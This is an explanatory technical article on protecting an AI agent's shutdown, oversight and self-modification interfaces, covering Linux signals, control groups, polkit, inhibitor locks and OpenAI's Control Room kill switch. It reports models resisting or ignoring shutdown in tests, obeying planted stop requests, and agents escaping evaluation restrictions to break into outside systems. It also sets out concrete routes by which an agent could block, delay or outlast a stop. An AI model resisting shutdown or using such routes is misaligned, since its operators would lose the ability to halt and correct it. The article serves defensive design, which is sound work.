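# Access Control for AI Agents' Shutdown and Self-Modification Interfaces

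## What is being protected, and from whom

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies and private users run agents to write programs, search the web, manage files and answer mail, often for long stretches without a person approving each step. Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with which users and programs may read a file, change a setting or end another program. It is usually used to protect data, but an agent's operators also need to be able to stop the agent, watch it and retrain it, and each of those abilities depends on computer operations that some software must allow or refuse. If the agent's own software can perform those operations, or prevent the operators from performing them, the operators have control only as long as the agent behaves well.

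### A coding agent and its parts

A developer at a software company might ask a coding agent that the company runs to repair a failing test in a payments program. The inference engine is the program that runs the model to produce text. Its server also holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It sends the developer's request and the relevant files to the inference engine, then checks the returned text for a tool call, a passage in an agreed format that names an action and its arguments. If the model has written a script that runs the tests, the harness starts a tool process, a separate running program, to execute the script. It then adds the results to the text, sends everything back to the engine, and repeats the cycle until the model's output marks the task as finished or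 the harness reaches its step limit.

The remaining parts do none of the repair work. A monitor reads a log of the tool calls and raises an alarm when a call looks wrong. A stop service halts the agent on request. A training service trains the model further and writes new weights. Human operators set the rules, approve risky actions and are accountable for the results. The harness, tool process, monitor and stop service share one Linux machine, each under its own account. The inference engine and the training service run elsewhere.

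*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and several of its relatives. It reports that in many such agents, the model, tools, memory and file access all operate inside one trust domain, with no enforced boundary between them. The study excluded coding agents because they usually have tighter boundaries, so the finding does not carry over to them directly. But a coding agent that a developer starts from her own terminal without a sandbox has the same weakness, because its harness and tools both run with her permissions.

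Three groups of operations in the example need protection. The stop interface covers any operation that halts, pauses or resumes the agent, or that delays or blocks a halt. It includes the command that ends the harness's process and a setting that postpones every halt until the current task ends. A program that can postpone a halt indefinitely does not need permission to resume after one. The oversight interface covers any operation that changes what the system logs, monitors, permits or approves, such as switching off the log that the monitor reads or adding a command to the list that the harness may run without asking. The modification interface covers changes to the model's weights or the agent's own code, such as writing a new weights file or installing a new version of the harness.

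Control over one of these groups can give a program control over another. For example, a program that can edit the permission list can give itself the right to block a stop, and one that can replace the harness can leave out the code that writes the log. Protecting only one interface therefore achieves little.

### Who may do what

When the stop service receives a request to halt the agent under an operator's name, it must check that the request really comes from that operator (authentication) and decide whether that operator may halt this agent (authorization). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the two terms separately in its glossary. It also defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and which the system can therefore hold accountable. The caller, meaning the process or account that the system records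 as having made the request, may differ from the principal on whose authority the request is made, as it routinely does when a harness makes calls on behalf of a developer.

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles matter most here. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly included accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, as well as normal operation, and concluded that such a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

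Agents make both principles harder to apply. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent chooses its own route to a goal and that different routes require different permissions, so nobody can specify the smallest sufficient set in advance. One action may also affect several tools and outside services, each of which needs its own check. The first problem is milder for the three interfaces than for files or web access. No sensible plan for repairing a payments test requires access to the model's weights or the monitor's log settings, so the harness doesn't need rights to them, whatever plan the model produces.

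The standard way to record such decisions is the access matrix, which comes from Butler Lampson's *Protection* (1971). Each row stands for a domain, Lampson's word for a context with its own set of powers, such as a process or a user's account. Each column stands for an object that needs protection. Each cell lists what the row's domain may do to the column's object, such as read it, write it or wake it up.

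Lampson arrived at the access matrix by way of a simpler design, in which processes share nothing and communicate only by messages. The system puts the sender's number at the front of each message, and the sender cannot alter it. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. This design isolates processes completely and prevents them from forging their identity, but nobody can force a process to do anything or destroy it, so a runaway process consumes resources indefinitely. Lampson fixed this by treating processes as objects in the matrix too, so that control over a process becomes a right that only some domains hold.

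The table below applies the matrix to the example. The same few objects recur, so each column shows one operation on one object. For example, stopping, resuming and blocking a stop all act on the running agent, while editing policy changes the permission list. A dash means no access.

| Component | Stop | Resume | Block a stop | Edit policy | Approve | Write weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
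| Inference engine | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Harness | its own tool process only | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tool process | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Monitor | through the stop service | – | – | – | – | – |
| Stop service | yes | on an operator's order | – | – | – | – |
| Training service | – | – | – | – | – | approved runs only |
| Human operators | through the stop service | through the stop service | – | two together | yes | – |

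This is one reasonable policy among several. The column for blocking a stop is empty but necessary, because the operation exists on most systems whether or not anyone listed it. Operators cannot write weights directly. They approve a training run and the training service writes the weights, so a thief with one operator's password cannot simply replace the model. Editing the policy takes two operators, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to change it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle separation of privilege.

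The policy column needs the closest scrutiny, since a right to edit the table is potentially a right to everything in it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a user called O'Hara and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read the file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he may change the list of who has access, whether he may change who may edit that list, and so on. The same series of checks is necessary for the harness and the stop column. Lampson dealt with a similar problem in debuggers, which are programs that inspect and control other programs. His rules allowed an access right to be marked "protected", mainly to stop a program being debugged from removing its debugger's access. A monitor and a stop service have much the same relation to the harness as a debugger has to the program it is debugging.

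A table of permissions needs a mechanism to enforce it. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* calls this mechanism the reference monitor and separates it from the protection system, which specifies who may do what. Every access must pass through the reference monitor, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. The concept grew out of work for the US Air Force, whose problem *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out on behalf of an expert panel. Verification was required because, as far as the panel knew, teams that set out to break into computer systems had always succeeded. The panel added that even a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown.

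By this standard, a sentence in the model's instructions telling it to leave the log alone is not a reference monitor. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that even if such a check correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%. They conclude that defences need deterministic checks outside the model, though they doubt that anyone can build provable guarantees while the model remains part of what the system trusts.

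### The missing row

The central difficulty of the subject is that an operating system keeps records of processes, accounts and files, but has no record for the model. To open a file or end another process, a process makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel looks up which account the process runs under and what that account may do. The model is not a process on the machine where the harness runs. Its output arrives there as text, which has no effect until the harness acts on it.

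Suppose the payments test hangs. The harness's developers set a time limit for this case, so after ten minutes the harness calls the kernel to end the tool process. On another day the test is running normally, but the model outputs a tool call to end it, perhaps because it misread a log, and the harness makes the same call to the kernel. Both times, the kernel allows the call because it comes from the harness's account and the harness is entitled to end that tool process. Nothing in the call records whether the time limit or the model's output prompted it. Lampson's unforgeable number would not help, because it identifies the sender of a message but not the reason it was sent.

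In practice, the model's output can therefore use any permission given to the harness that one of the harness's tools reaches. It is prudent to fill in the harness's row as if the model chose every call. Pirch and colleagues recommend something similar when they compare an agent with an operating system, with the model as the user, the harness (their "agent runtime") as the kernel, and tools as system calls. The comparison sets the right level of distrust, because an operating system has to remain secure whatever its users do. But a real kernel has an account for each of its users and none for the model, so someone has to build the boundary that the comparison assumes.

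Separate processes partly solve this. In the example, the tool process runs model-written code under its own account, so the kernel can attribute everything from that account to the model. The harness's calls still mix the model's actions with the harness's own. Moving the check to a place where more of the meaning is visible helps with those calls but involves a trade-off, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe as a semantic gap, the distance between what a check can observe and what the action means. For an agent that operates a web browser, rules about clicks and keystrokes are nearly useless, while rules about the requests the browser sends to websites can express limits such as "may comment on this page only". The harness has more context than either, including the developer's original request, but it is also the component under suspicion. One solution is a separate authorization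 service that receives each proposed action with its context and decides outside the agent's process whether to allow it.

### Four sources of a bad request

The simplest threat is a mistake, such as a model misreading its task and deleting the log directory to free disk space, or an operator halting the wrong agent. Ordinary barriers stop most mistakes, because nothing is searching for a way around them. Anderson found that the commercial systems of 1972 had controls of this kind. Their designers had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic and built the controls to contain accidents. Anderson judged them totally inadequate against a hostile user.

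Injected instructions come from an outsider who writes text that the agent will read, in a web page or a code comment, hoping the model will treat it as an order. The attacker needs no account on the machine. If the harness then uses its own rights on the outsider's behalf, security engineers call it a confused deputy. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind who also knows the agent's source code and default settings. They treat the model as completely untrusted because they see little prospect of making models resist such manipulation.

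In compromised software, the hostile instructions are in the code of a tool, a library or the harness itself, and the model may not be involved. OpenClaw, for example, had over 100 published vulnerabilities by the spring of 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues. In February of that year, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for it.

The remaining threat is a model whose output works against its operators with no outsider involved. Tests since 2025 have found some models interfering with their own shutdown. In the latest test of how models respond to stop requests, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), none of seven models complied in every scenario. Researchers disagree about how much such results show. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, takes them seriously but acknowledges that the test situations are stylized, that models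 often suspect a test, and that no one has measured how often such behaviour occurs in real use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) goes further and interprets most of the results for twelve of the models in one prominent study as evidence against widespread resistance. Access-control designers don't need to settle this dispute, because the rule that keeps injected instructions from reaching the stop service also blocks the model's unprompted output, and the threat of injected instructions is enough to justify the rule.

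Whether the cause is injected instructions, compromised software or a model working against its operators, the request comes from an account that is authorized to use the machine. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared computer system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. In the second volume of the Air Force study, Anderson wrote that existing systems were weakest where users could write and run their own programs, as a coding agent routinely does.

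### Two ways for a stop to fail

An agent can carry on after its operator orders it to stop, because of a fault, a setting or interference. Operators need a stop that works, and legislators have begun to require one for some systems. Someone with no right to halt the agent can also manage to stop it. This would fall under what Saltzer and Schroeder call unauthorized denial of use, which they class as a form of sabotage. The coding agent may lose an afternoon's work this way, but stopping an agent that watches a network for intruders may be the first step of an intrusion.

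Guarding against either failure makes the other more likely. Each caller added to the stop column improves the chance that a needed halt gets through, but also gives an attacker one more account to steal. Saltzer and Schroeder advised systems to refuse access unless a rule grants it, reasoning that a mistake then causes a refusal, which is safe and soon noticed. That reasoning does not hold for stop requests. If one is mistakenly refused, the agent keeps running, and on an interface that operators rarely use, the mistake may go unnoticed until they need it.

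Biyani and colleagues used command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 to measure how often models ignored genuine stop requests and how often they obeyed planted ones. With no way to check who had sent a request, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4.0% of genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 requests that the researchers had planted in the data it was reading. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of the planted requests but failed to comply with 47.5% of the genuine ones. When the researchers gave the models a tool for verifying a request's signature, non-compliance fell to 11.7% for Qwen and from 29.1% to 3.9% for Kimi K3, but rose slightly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The size of the improvement is approximate because the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. Even with the tool, some models confirmed that a request was genuine and continued anyway.

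In all these runs, the model decided whether to stop. The stop service in the example ends the processes without consulting the model. The model therefore has no chance to refuse a genuine order or notice a false one, so any halt request that the service accepts as coming from an operator will take effect, whoever sent it.

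## Operating-system rules for stopping a process

The stop service halts the coding agent by asking the kernel to send the harness a signal, a short numbered message from one process to another. A program that receives SIGTERM, the usual request to finish, may save its work first or ignore the signal. No program can ignore SIGKILL, which ends a process, or SIGSTOP, which pauses it until a SIGCONT arrives. Any process on the machine can ask the kernel to send these signals, including a tool process running code that the model just wrote, so which processes can stop the agent depends on which requests the kernel refuses.

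### The rule for signals

According to the Linux manual page *kill(2)*, a process may signal another if its own real or effective user ID equals the target's real or saved user ID. User IDs are numbers that identify accounts, and each process has three. The real user ID normally shows which account started the process, the kernel checks the effective user ID for most purposes, and the process can switch back to the saved user ID. The three are usually equal. They differ mainly when a program runs with its owner's rights instead of those of the person who started it.

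A process that fails this test needs CAP_KILL, one of the separate powers into which Linux divides the administrator's authority. Linux manuals call these powers capabilities, but that word has an older, different meaning in computer security, so "Linux privilege" is clearer. The sender must hold CAP_KILL in the target's user namespace, which is a separate set of user IDs and privileges, often used by containers. A process can be the administrator inside one namespace and have no power over processes outside it.

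SIGCONT has a looser rule. A process may send it to any other process in the same session, even one running under a different account. A session is a set of processes that usually come from one login or terminal. If an operator pauses the harness with SIGSTOP and the tool process shares its session, the tool process can resume the harness with SIGCONT. Starting the tool process in its own session removes this permission.

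Operators can test whether a process has permission to signal another without stopping anything. When a process sends signal number 0, the kernel checks that the target exists and that the sender has permission, but delivers nothing. A stop service that runs this check against the harness every few minutes would detect that it had lost permission before anyone needed to stop the harness.

### The coding agent under three sets of rules

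If the harness, tool process, monitor and stop service all run under one account, their user IDs match and each can stop the others. The tool process can then kill the monitor watching it or the stop service meant to end it. This can happen by accident, because one form of the `kill` system call signals every process the caller is allowed to signal. A clean-up script that used it carelessly would end the harness, monitor and stop service together. A developer who starts an agent from her own terminal without a sandbox usually has this arrangement, and the agent can also end her editor and browser.

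If each component has a separate account, as in the example, none of the four can stop any other. This protects the monitor from the tool process, but it also prevents the harness from ending a test that hangs and the stop service from stopping the harness. CAP_KILL would restore both abilities, but it covers every process in the user namespace, so a harness that held it could also kill the monitor. Overlapping user IDs don't solve the problem either, because if the tool process keeps the harness's account as its real user ID, each can stop the other.

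Separate accounts also give no protection if a process can switch between them. A harness that runs as root, the administrator's account, normally holds CAP_KILL from the start. A tool process can obtain it if its account may run sudo, the standard program for acting as the administrator, without a password. Linux's no_new_privs setting prevents a process and its descendants from gaining rights by starting programs such as sudo. The software that launches the tool process should turn this setting on before any model-written code runs.

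The user-ID rule is a form of discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file or process decides who may use it. Mandatory access control adds system-wide rules that owners and ordinary programs cannot change. SELinux, a widely used implementation for Linux, gives each process a label called a domain. Its policy lists what each domain may do to others, and the kernel refuses anything not listed. A signal must pass both this check and the user-ID check.

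In the third arrangement, the harness and the stop service hold CAP_KILL, and the SELinux policy limits how they can use it. The stop service may signal the harness and the tool process. The harness may send SIGKILL only to the tool process. The tool process and the monitor may not stop any other component. Nothing in the deployment can stop the monitor or the stop service, so only the service manager that started them (systemd, on most distributions) can do so. These rights match the access matrix.

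SELinux has separate permissions for SIGKILL, for SIGSTOP, for the existence check with signal 0, and for the signal that reports the end of a child process. One general permission covers all other signals. A policy can therefore let a component pause the harness but not resume it, but a component that may send SIGTERM may also send SIGCONT. The separate permissions also weaken the routine test described above, because a successful check with signal 0 no longer proves that the sender may send SIGKILL. If someone switches SELinux to permissive mode, in which it records violations without preventing them, the harness can again use CAP_KILL to signal the monitor.

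Writing an SELinux policy requires an administrator, but any program can use Landlock, a newer Linux mechanism, to permanently restrict itself and its future children (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). One such restriction blocks signals to processes outside the sandbox. On the developer's laptop, the harness can start the tool process in such a sandbox even though both run under her account. The tool process can then signal only processes in the same sandbox or in sandboxes nested within it, while the harness, which is outside, can still end the tool process. Programs cannot add exceptions to this restriction, although threads of a single process can always signal one another.

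Before Fahimi's *Landlock* patches of 2024, a sandboxed process could still send SIGKILL to processes outside its sandbox. This is still true on older kernels, where the sample code in the documentation drops the signal restriction and continues. Salaün recommends this best-effort approach because some protection is better for users than none. It suits a photo viewer, but a harness that runs model-written code next to its own monitor should fail closed, refusing to run the code when the signal restriction is unavailable.

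A process in a process ID (PID) namespace can see and signal only the processes in that namespace and any nested within it. If the tool process runs in a container with its own PID namespace and the monitor runs outside, the tool process has no process ID with which to signal the monitor. Processes outside can still see and signal those inside. The protection disappears if an administrator starts the container with access to all the machine's processes, a common setting for debugging tools.

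Restrictions on signals do not cover requests to other programs, so a tool process that cannot kill the monitor may still be able to have systemd or a container service do it. If that service carries out the request without checking who sent it, it becomes a confused deputy. Landlock can block connections to local services outside the sandbox as of version 9 of its interface, and version 12 can also prevent a sandboxed process from using privileges such as CAP_KILL. A process that can write to another process's memory can disable it without sending a signal, so this kind of access needs to be restricted too.

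### Stopping a whole tree of processes

Suppose the harness is running a script that the model wrote, and the script has started a test server in the background. If an operator stops the harness with SIGKILL, the signal ends only the harness. The script and the test server keep running because Linux does not normally end a process when its parent dies. If the script was halfway through deleting old database records, it will finish deleting them.

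An older remedy is to signal a process group, a set of related processes that share a group number. However, programs can leave their group, and background servers routinely do so when they start. According to *kill(2)*, the call also reports success if the kernel delivered at least one signal, so the stop service may receive a success code while processes it had no permission to signal keep running. For login sessions, systemd provides a signalling call that takes either "leader" or "all", and "leader" signals only the session's main process.

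The stop service could instead list the harness's descendants and kill them one at a time, but a process can start a new child between the listing and the kill. The kernel also reuses process IDs, so a late signal may reach an unrelated program.

Control groups avoid these problems. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation of the feature, describes a tree of groups in which every process belongs to exactly one group and each new process starts in its parent's group. Linux presents each group as a directory of files, and writing 1 to the group's cgroup.kill file sends SIGKILL to every process in that group and in all groups below it. To catch processes created during the operation, the kernel patch that introduced the file, *cgroup*, marks the group before the killing starts. The kernel checks for this mark whenever a process is created and kills any new process in a marked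 group before it can run any of the program's code.

Another file contains a value that shows whether any live process remains in the group or its subgroups. The stop service can wait for this value to fall to 0, which is much better evidence that the stop is complete than a success code from the signal call.

A control group can also pause its processes. Writing 1 to cgroup.freeze stops all of them until someone reverses the setting. Freezing can take some time, so a separate entry shows when it is complete. SIGKILL still works on frozen processes, so an operator can freeze the agent, find out what it was doing, and then end it or let it continue. An immediate SIGKILL may leave a half-written file and no process to examine.

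Freezing adds two ways to resume an agent, and both need protection. Anyone who can write to the freeze file can reverse the setting, and a process moved out of a frozen group starts running again. According to Heo, the kernel limits both. A group stays frozen as long as any group above it is frozen, so the operator should freeze a parent group that the harness cannot write to. Moving a process also requires write access to the nearest group that contains both its old and new locations, so a harness that controls only its own branch of the tree can rearrange processes within that branch but cannot move one out.

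Since these controls are files, ordinary file permissions determine who may use them. This gives the harness a better way to end a hung test. The software that launches the tool process can put it in its own control group and give the harness's account write access to that group's kill file. The harness can then end the tool process and everything it has started, but without CAP_KILL it cannot signal the monitor. Unlike the third arrangement, this one protects the monitor even if SELinux is off.

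Killing a control group does not stop work that the agent has handed off outside the group. If the tool process uses the system's scheduler to run a job at midnight, the job will start in the scheduler's control group. A container service also starts containers in groups of its own, and work on other machines needs a separate stop. The harness may restart too, because operators often set the service manager to restart failed services, and a harness killed with SIGKILL looks like one. The stop order should therefore go through the service manager or switch off the automatic restart.

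### Shutting down the machine

An operator who cannot isolate the agent can turn off the whole machine. The harness should not have permission to do this, because turning off the machine also stops the monitor and the stop service, and so switches off oversight.

The Linux kernel has a system call that halts or restarts the machine immediately, and only a process with the privilege CAP_SYS_BOOT may use it. The same privilege lets a process load a replacement kernel, unless signature checks prevent it, and that kernel need not enforce any of the rules above. According to the manual for systemd's *poweroff* command, a forced power-off does not contact the init system, the first process on the machine, which normally stops services in order. File systems usually do not close properly either, and the last entries in the monitor's log may be lost.

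Orderly shutdowns usually go through logind, the part of systemd that tracks logins. According to systemd's *org.freedesktop.login1* manual, the main purpose of logind's shutdown calls is to apply polkit policy, so that users without administrator rights can turn off a machine. Polkit decides whether a caller may perform a given administrative action. To decide correctly, it must identify the caller correctly, and it has sometimes failed to do so.

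The table shows default settings from a policy file that systemd published no later than May 2024. Distributions and administrators can change these defaults. Where the table lists "Administrator", someone must first authenticate as an administrator.

| Action | Active local session | Inactive local session | Any other caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power off or restart | yes | administrator | administrator |
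| Halt without cutting the power | administrator | administrator | administrator |
| Power off despite a program's objection | administrator | administrator | administrator |
| Delay a shutdown | yes | yes | yes |
| Block a shutdown | yes | yes | no |
| Take over the power button | yes | yes | no |

The last column covers anyone who is not logged in at the machine's own screen and keyboard. In polkit's files this setting is named "allow_any". In *PSA*, a reply on a Fedora mailing list, de Goede (2014) quotes a message in which the developer Stef Walter calls it poorly named. The setting applies to remote logins and background services, such as the harness in the example. An agent that a developer starts on her own desktop falls under the first column, so it can turn off the machine without a password.

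Under these defaults, more callers can obstruct a shutdown than can order one. For example, a background service needs an administrator's approval to power off the machine but not to delay a shutdown. Operators should also test the agent's account directly instead of relying on a printed list of settings. SUSE's *The Polkit authentication framework* notes that on its enterprise server, the command that displays these settings takes into account only the upstream defaults.

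Windows controls local shutdown through a user right. According to Microsoft's *Shut down the system*, administrators and backup operators hold this right by default on stand-alone servers, and ordinary users also hold it on client computers. Shutting down a computer over the network requires a different right. A program can generally use the rights of the user who runs it, so a coding agent on an ordinary Windows laptop can usually shut the laptop down.

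The right to shut down Windows includes the right to cancel a shutdown, so an administrator who grants it to a monitor also lets the monitor cancel a shutdown someone else started. A change to this right takes effect only when the account next logs on, so an operator who removes it from a running agent's account must restart the agent before the change applies.

### Delaying or blocking a shutdown

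A program can request an inhibitor lock from logind to block or delay a future shutdown. One good reason to allow this, given in systemd's *Inhibitor Locks*, is that losing power while a package manager is halfway through an upgrade could leave the machine unable to start. A lock in "block" mode makes shutdown requests fail until the program releases it. A "delay" lock only postpones the shutdown, up to a maximum that the administrator sets (five seconds in the documentation's example).

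An agent that takes one of these locks is using the stop interface, even though the lock doesn't stop any process. It can cause trouble this way without disobeying anyone. For example, the agent might write a deployment script that, like the package manager, takes a block lock to avoid being interrupted. If the script then hangs, an operator's ordinary shutdown command will fail.

Since systemd version 257, block locks have applied to administrators as well as other users. In earlier versions, they applied only to users without administrator rights, and exempted the user who held the lock. The older behaviour is still available as a separate mode called "block-weak". A shutdown request may therefore fail if it comes from a stop service that runs as root and was written for an earlier version. The newer calls accept a flag that overrides both kinds of block but not delay locks. An emergency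 stop should use this flag, and its designers should test it while another program holds a lock.

Operators can also remove a lock by killing the processes that hold it. Logind represents each lock as an open file, and the lock disappears once every copy of that file is closed. The kernel closes a process's copies when the process dies, but a child process may have inherited a copy, so killing only the parent may not be enough. Killing the agent's whole control group before shutting down the machine releases every lock whose copies are all inside that group.

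Logind can list the current locks to help an operator decide whether to override one. For each lock, it shows the program's name, its reason for taking the lock, the process ID and the user ID. The program supplies the name and reason as free text, so a lock labelled "Package Updater" may come from any program. The process ID and user ID are better evidence because they identify the process that made the request.

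Operators can use polkit rules to deny the agent's accounts both block and delay locks. This should do little harm, since the *Inhibitor Locks* document tells developers to treat a refusal as minor and continue without the lock. A short delay is easier to justify for the monitor, which could use it to write its last log entries before the machine shuts down. The power-button lock lets a desktop show a dialog when someone presses the button, but logind does not respond to the button while a program holds the lock. An operator who regards the button as a last resort should make sure that the agent cannot take that lock.

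AlmaLinux distributes an SELinux policy file that further limits who may shut down the machine. The policy runs the shutdown command in its own domain and defines a rule that an administrator can use to admit other domains and roles to it. A harness whose domain has no such rule does not gain the shutdown command's powers by starting it. The policy covers only the command, so the administrator also needs to prevent the harness from calling logind directly and from holding CAP_SYS_BOOT.

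### Shielding the monitor from an administrator

Under all the rules so far, someone, usually the machine's administrator, can still kill the monitor. Makers of anti-virus software have long faced the same problem, because malware that gains administrator rights often begins by ending the security software. Since Windows 8.1, Microsoft has let anti-malware services run as protected processes. It first built these for Windows Vista to prevent other programs from copying films and music during playback. The kernel blocks ordinary programs, even those with administrator rights, from ending a protected service or altering its memory. A vendor needs a driver signed by Microsoft to get this protection.

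The kernel enforces this protection, so it does not hold against hostile code already running in the kernel. Administrators can usually put code there by installing drivers. The protection also does not repair faults in the protected program. If a protected security service freezes, the administrator's usual tools cannot end it, and restarting the machine may be the only remedy.

For an agent, the monitor and the stop service would benefit from this kind of shield. Both are small, and neither runs model-written code. Shielding the harness would be a serious mistake, because operators could not end it with the ordinary tools.

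## Stopping an agent by refusing it model output

Suppose the developer asks for something larger than a repaired test, and the harness divides the work among four sub-agents. These are copies of the agent with narrower tasks, each running on its own cloud machine with its own harness and tool process. If an operator kills the control group on the original machine, the four sub-agents keep working, because a kernel can signal only the processes it runs itself. Requests from the killed harness may still be waiting in the inference engine's queue. A job scheduler may also detect the missing worker and start a replacement. To kill every process, an operator has to find and reach every machine before any sub-agent starts another.

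However, all of these harnesses need the inference engine. If the engine stops replying, a harness can run the tool calls it already has but gets no new ones. The operator doesn't need to know where the harnesses are running. The stop service doesn't need CAP_KILL, or even an account on those machines, because the engine is only withholding its own output. Stopping the agent this way also doesn't rely on the model following an instruction, because the engine refuses the request before running the model.

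### A check before each response

OpenAI announced a system of this kind, Control Room, on 9 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every workload in the company's research infrastructure that uses model output, including data processing and the agent runs OpenAI uses to train and evaluate models.

ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) describes the sequence for a single job. A researcher starts the job, and its code registers with Control Room, names an approved safety case and receives an identifier. The code attaches this identifier to each request it sends to an inference engine. Before generating anything, the engine passes the identifier to Control Room, which confirms that the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an order to Control Room, which marks the identifier as stopped. The job's code keeps running and sends its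 next request, but Control Room denies permission and the engine returns nothing.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that one order covers all the models and engines a job uses. In the example, the operator could stop the harness and its four sub-agents together if they shared an identifier. Queued requests should also fail if the engine runs its check just before generating a response, not when the request arrives.

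A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI requires one for every research workload in which a model acts as an agent. This requirement gives Control Room a reason to refuse some jobs before they start, as well as a way to stop them later. But researchers name the safety case in the job's code, which they write and change. Someone has to make sure that a case approved for a harmless evaluation isn't used for a very different job.

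A stopped job would regain access to model output if it could use another job's identifier or register again. Re-registration could happen without any bad intent if a scheduler restarts failed jobs automatically. A stop order should therefore also block new registrations for the same work until someone lifts the order.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the inference layer rather than in the jobs themselves because its research code is decentralised and changes too often to host a critical protection. The inference layer has fewer, more uniform code paths. This choice applies the requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify, since a few engines are much easier to review than every experiment that uses them.

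Identifiers also allow much narrower stops than the one OpenAI made a few months earlier. In July 2026, agents in one of its security evaluations escaped their restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing frontier-model inference in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

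### The price of a faster stop

A job can keep making progress for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. OpenAI attributes this delay to a caching layer that it needs to handle the volume of traffic, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports. When an engine checks whether a job may continue, it stores the answer and can serve the job for a fixed time without checking again. If a stop order arrives just after the engine has stored its answer, the engine will keep serving the job until that answer expires.

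Let N be the number of active job-engine pairs, each made up of one job and one engine currently serving it, and let T be the number of seconds an engine keeps an answer. A pair in constant use needs a new answer every T seconds, so the central service receives about N/T checks per second. The table shows the trade-off for 70,000 pairs. All its figures are illustrative and do not describe OpenAI's actual traffic.

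| Cache lifetime | Checks per second | Longest delay due to caching | Pairs interrupted by a 5-second outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 2,000 | 35 seconds | about 14% |
| 10 seconds | 7,000 | 10 seconds | 50% |
| 1 second | 70,000 | 1 second | all |

Without a cache, the load depends on the number of requests. If each pair made ten requests per second, the service would have to answer 700,000 checks per second, and every response would wait for a check.

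Jobs that use many engines usually take close to the maximum time to stop. A stop order reaches each engine at a random point in its cache lifetime, T, so a job that uses one engine continues for T/2 on average, or 17.5 seconds if T is 35 seconds. A job that uses several engines continues until the last stored answer expires. If it uses k engines whose cache timers are independent, it continues for T × k/(k + 1) on average, or about 33 seconds for 20 engines.

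During a 35-second delay, a model that generates 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second would produce 3,500 of them, enough for dozens of short commands, and a training job may run thousands of copies of the model at once. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. Shortening the cache lifetime would help, but the load would rise towards one check per request. The central service could instead send each stop order directly to the engines, which would then discard their stored answers. Stop orders are rare, so this would add little traffic. An engine could miss the message, so the stored answers should still expire. The delay would then usually be the time it takes to deliver a message, and at worst 35 seconds.

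Long responses can also cause delay, because an engine that checks a job's authorization only before starting a response might spend several minutes finishing it after the authorization has ended. To guarantee a 35-second limit, the engine has to cut off responses in progress, repeat the check while generating, or keep every response short.

### When the check is unavailable or missing

Control Room fails closed. If a fault or an attacker disables it, the engines deny all requests until it is working again. CIOL reports that this rule already applied to frontier-model research when OpenAI announced the system, and that the company expected to extend it to its other research within days.

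An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling Control Room, since it would lose its own supply of model output. But anyone who can disable Control Room can halt all the research that depends on it, which makes the service an attractive target for sabotage. Caching reduces the disruption from short outages, as the last column of the table shows, because engines can keep using stored answers. A shorter cache lifetime reduces this protection, and with no cache, even a momentary fault in the central service would interrupt every job.

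The monitors need separate treatment because, according to CIOL, they are AI models too. If they receive model output under the same rule as the jobs they watch, a Control Room outage will stop the monitors while the jobs' ordinary code keeps running. Designers can avoid this by supplying the monitors with model output independently or by freezing the jobs' processes until Control Room is back.

Failing closed has no effect on an engine that never contacts Control Room. A researcher might set one up for a quick experiment and forget to include the check. OpenAI continuously searches for unauthorized engines that could bypass or disable the system, and uses AI agents for some of this work. But a search can only find a bypass that already exists, and it may miss some. A stronger defence is to make the model's weights available only to engines that perform the check, so that an unauthorized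 engine has nothing to run. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published an independent assessment showing that it has eliminated every bypass.

After its own engine refuses it output, an agent could also get output from another company's model if its harness can connect to one. Refusing output therefore stops an agent only if network rules block its access to other models.

### A run that continued for hours after the alarm

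In September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in its training environment's network restrictions. CIOL reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the relevant request, that a human reviewer acknowledged it roughly three minutes later, and that staff stopped the training run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it should have.

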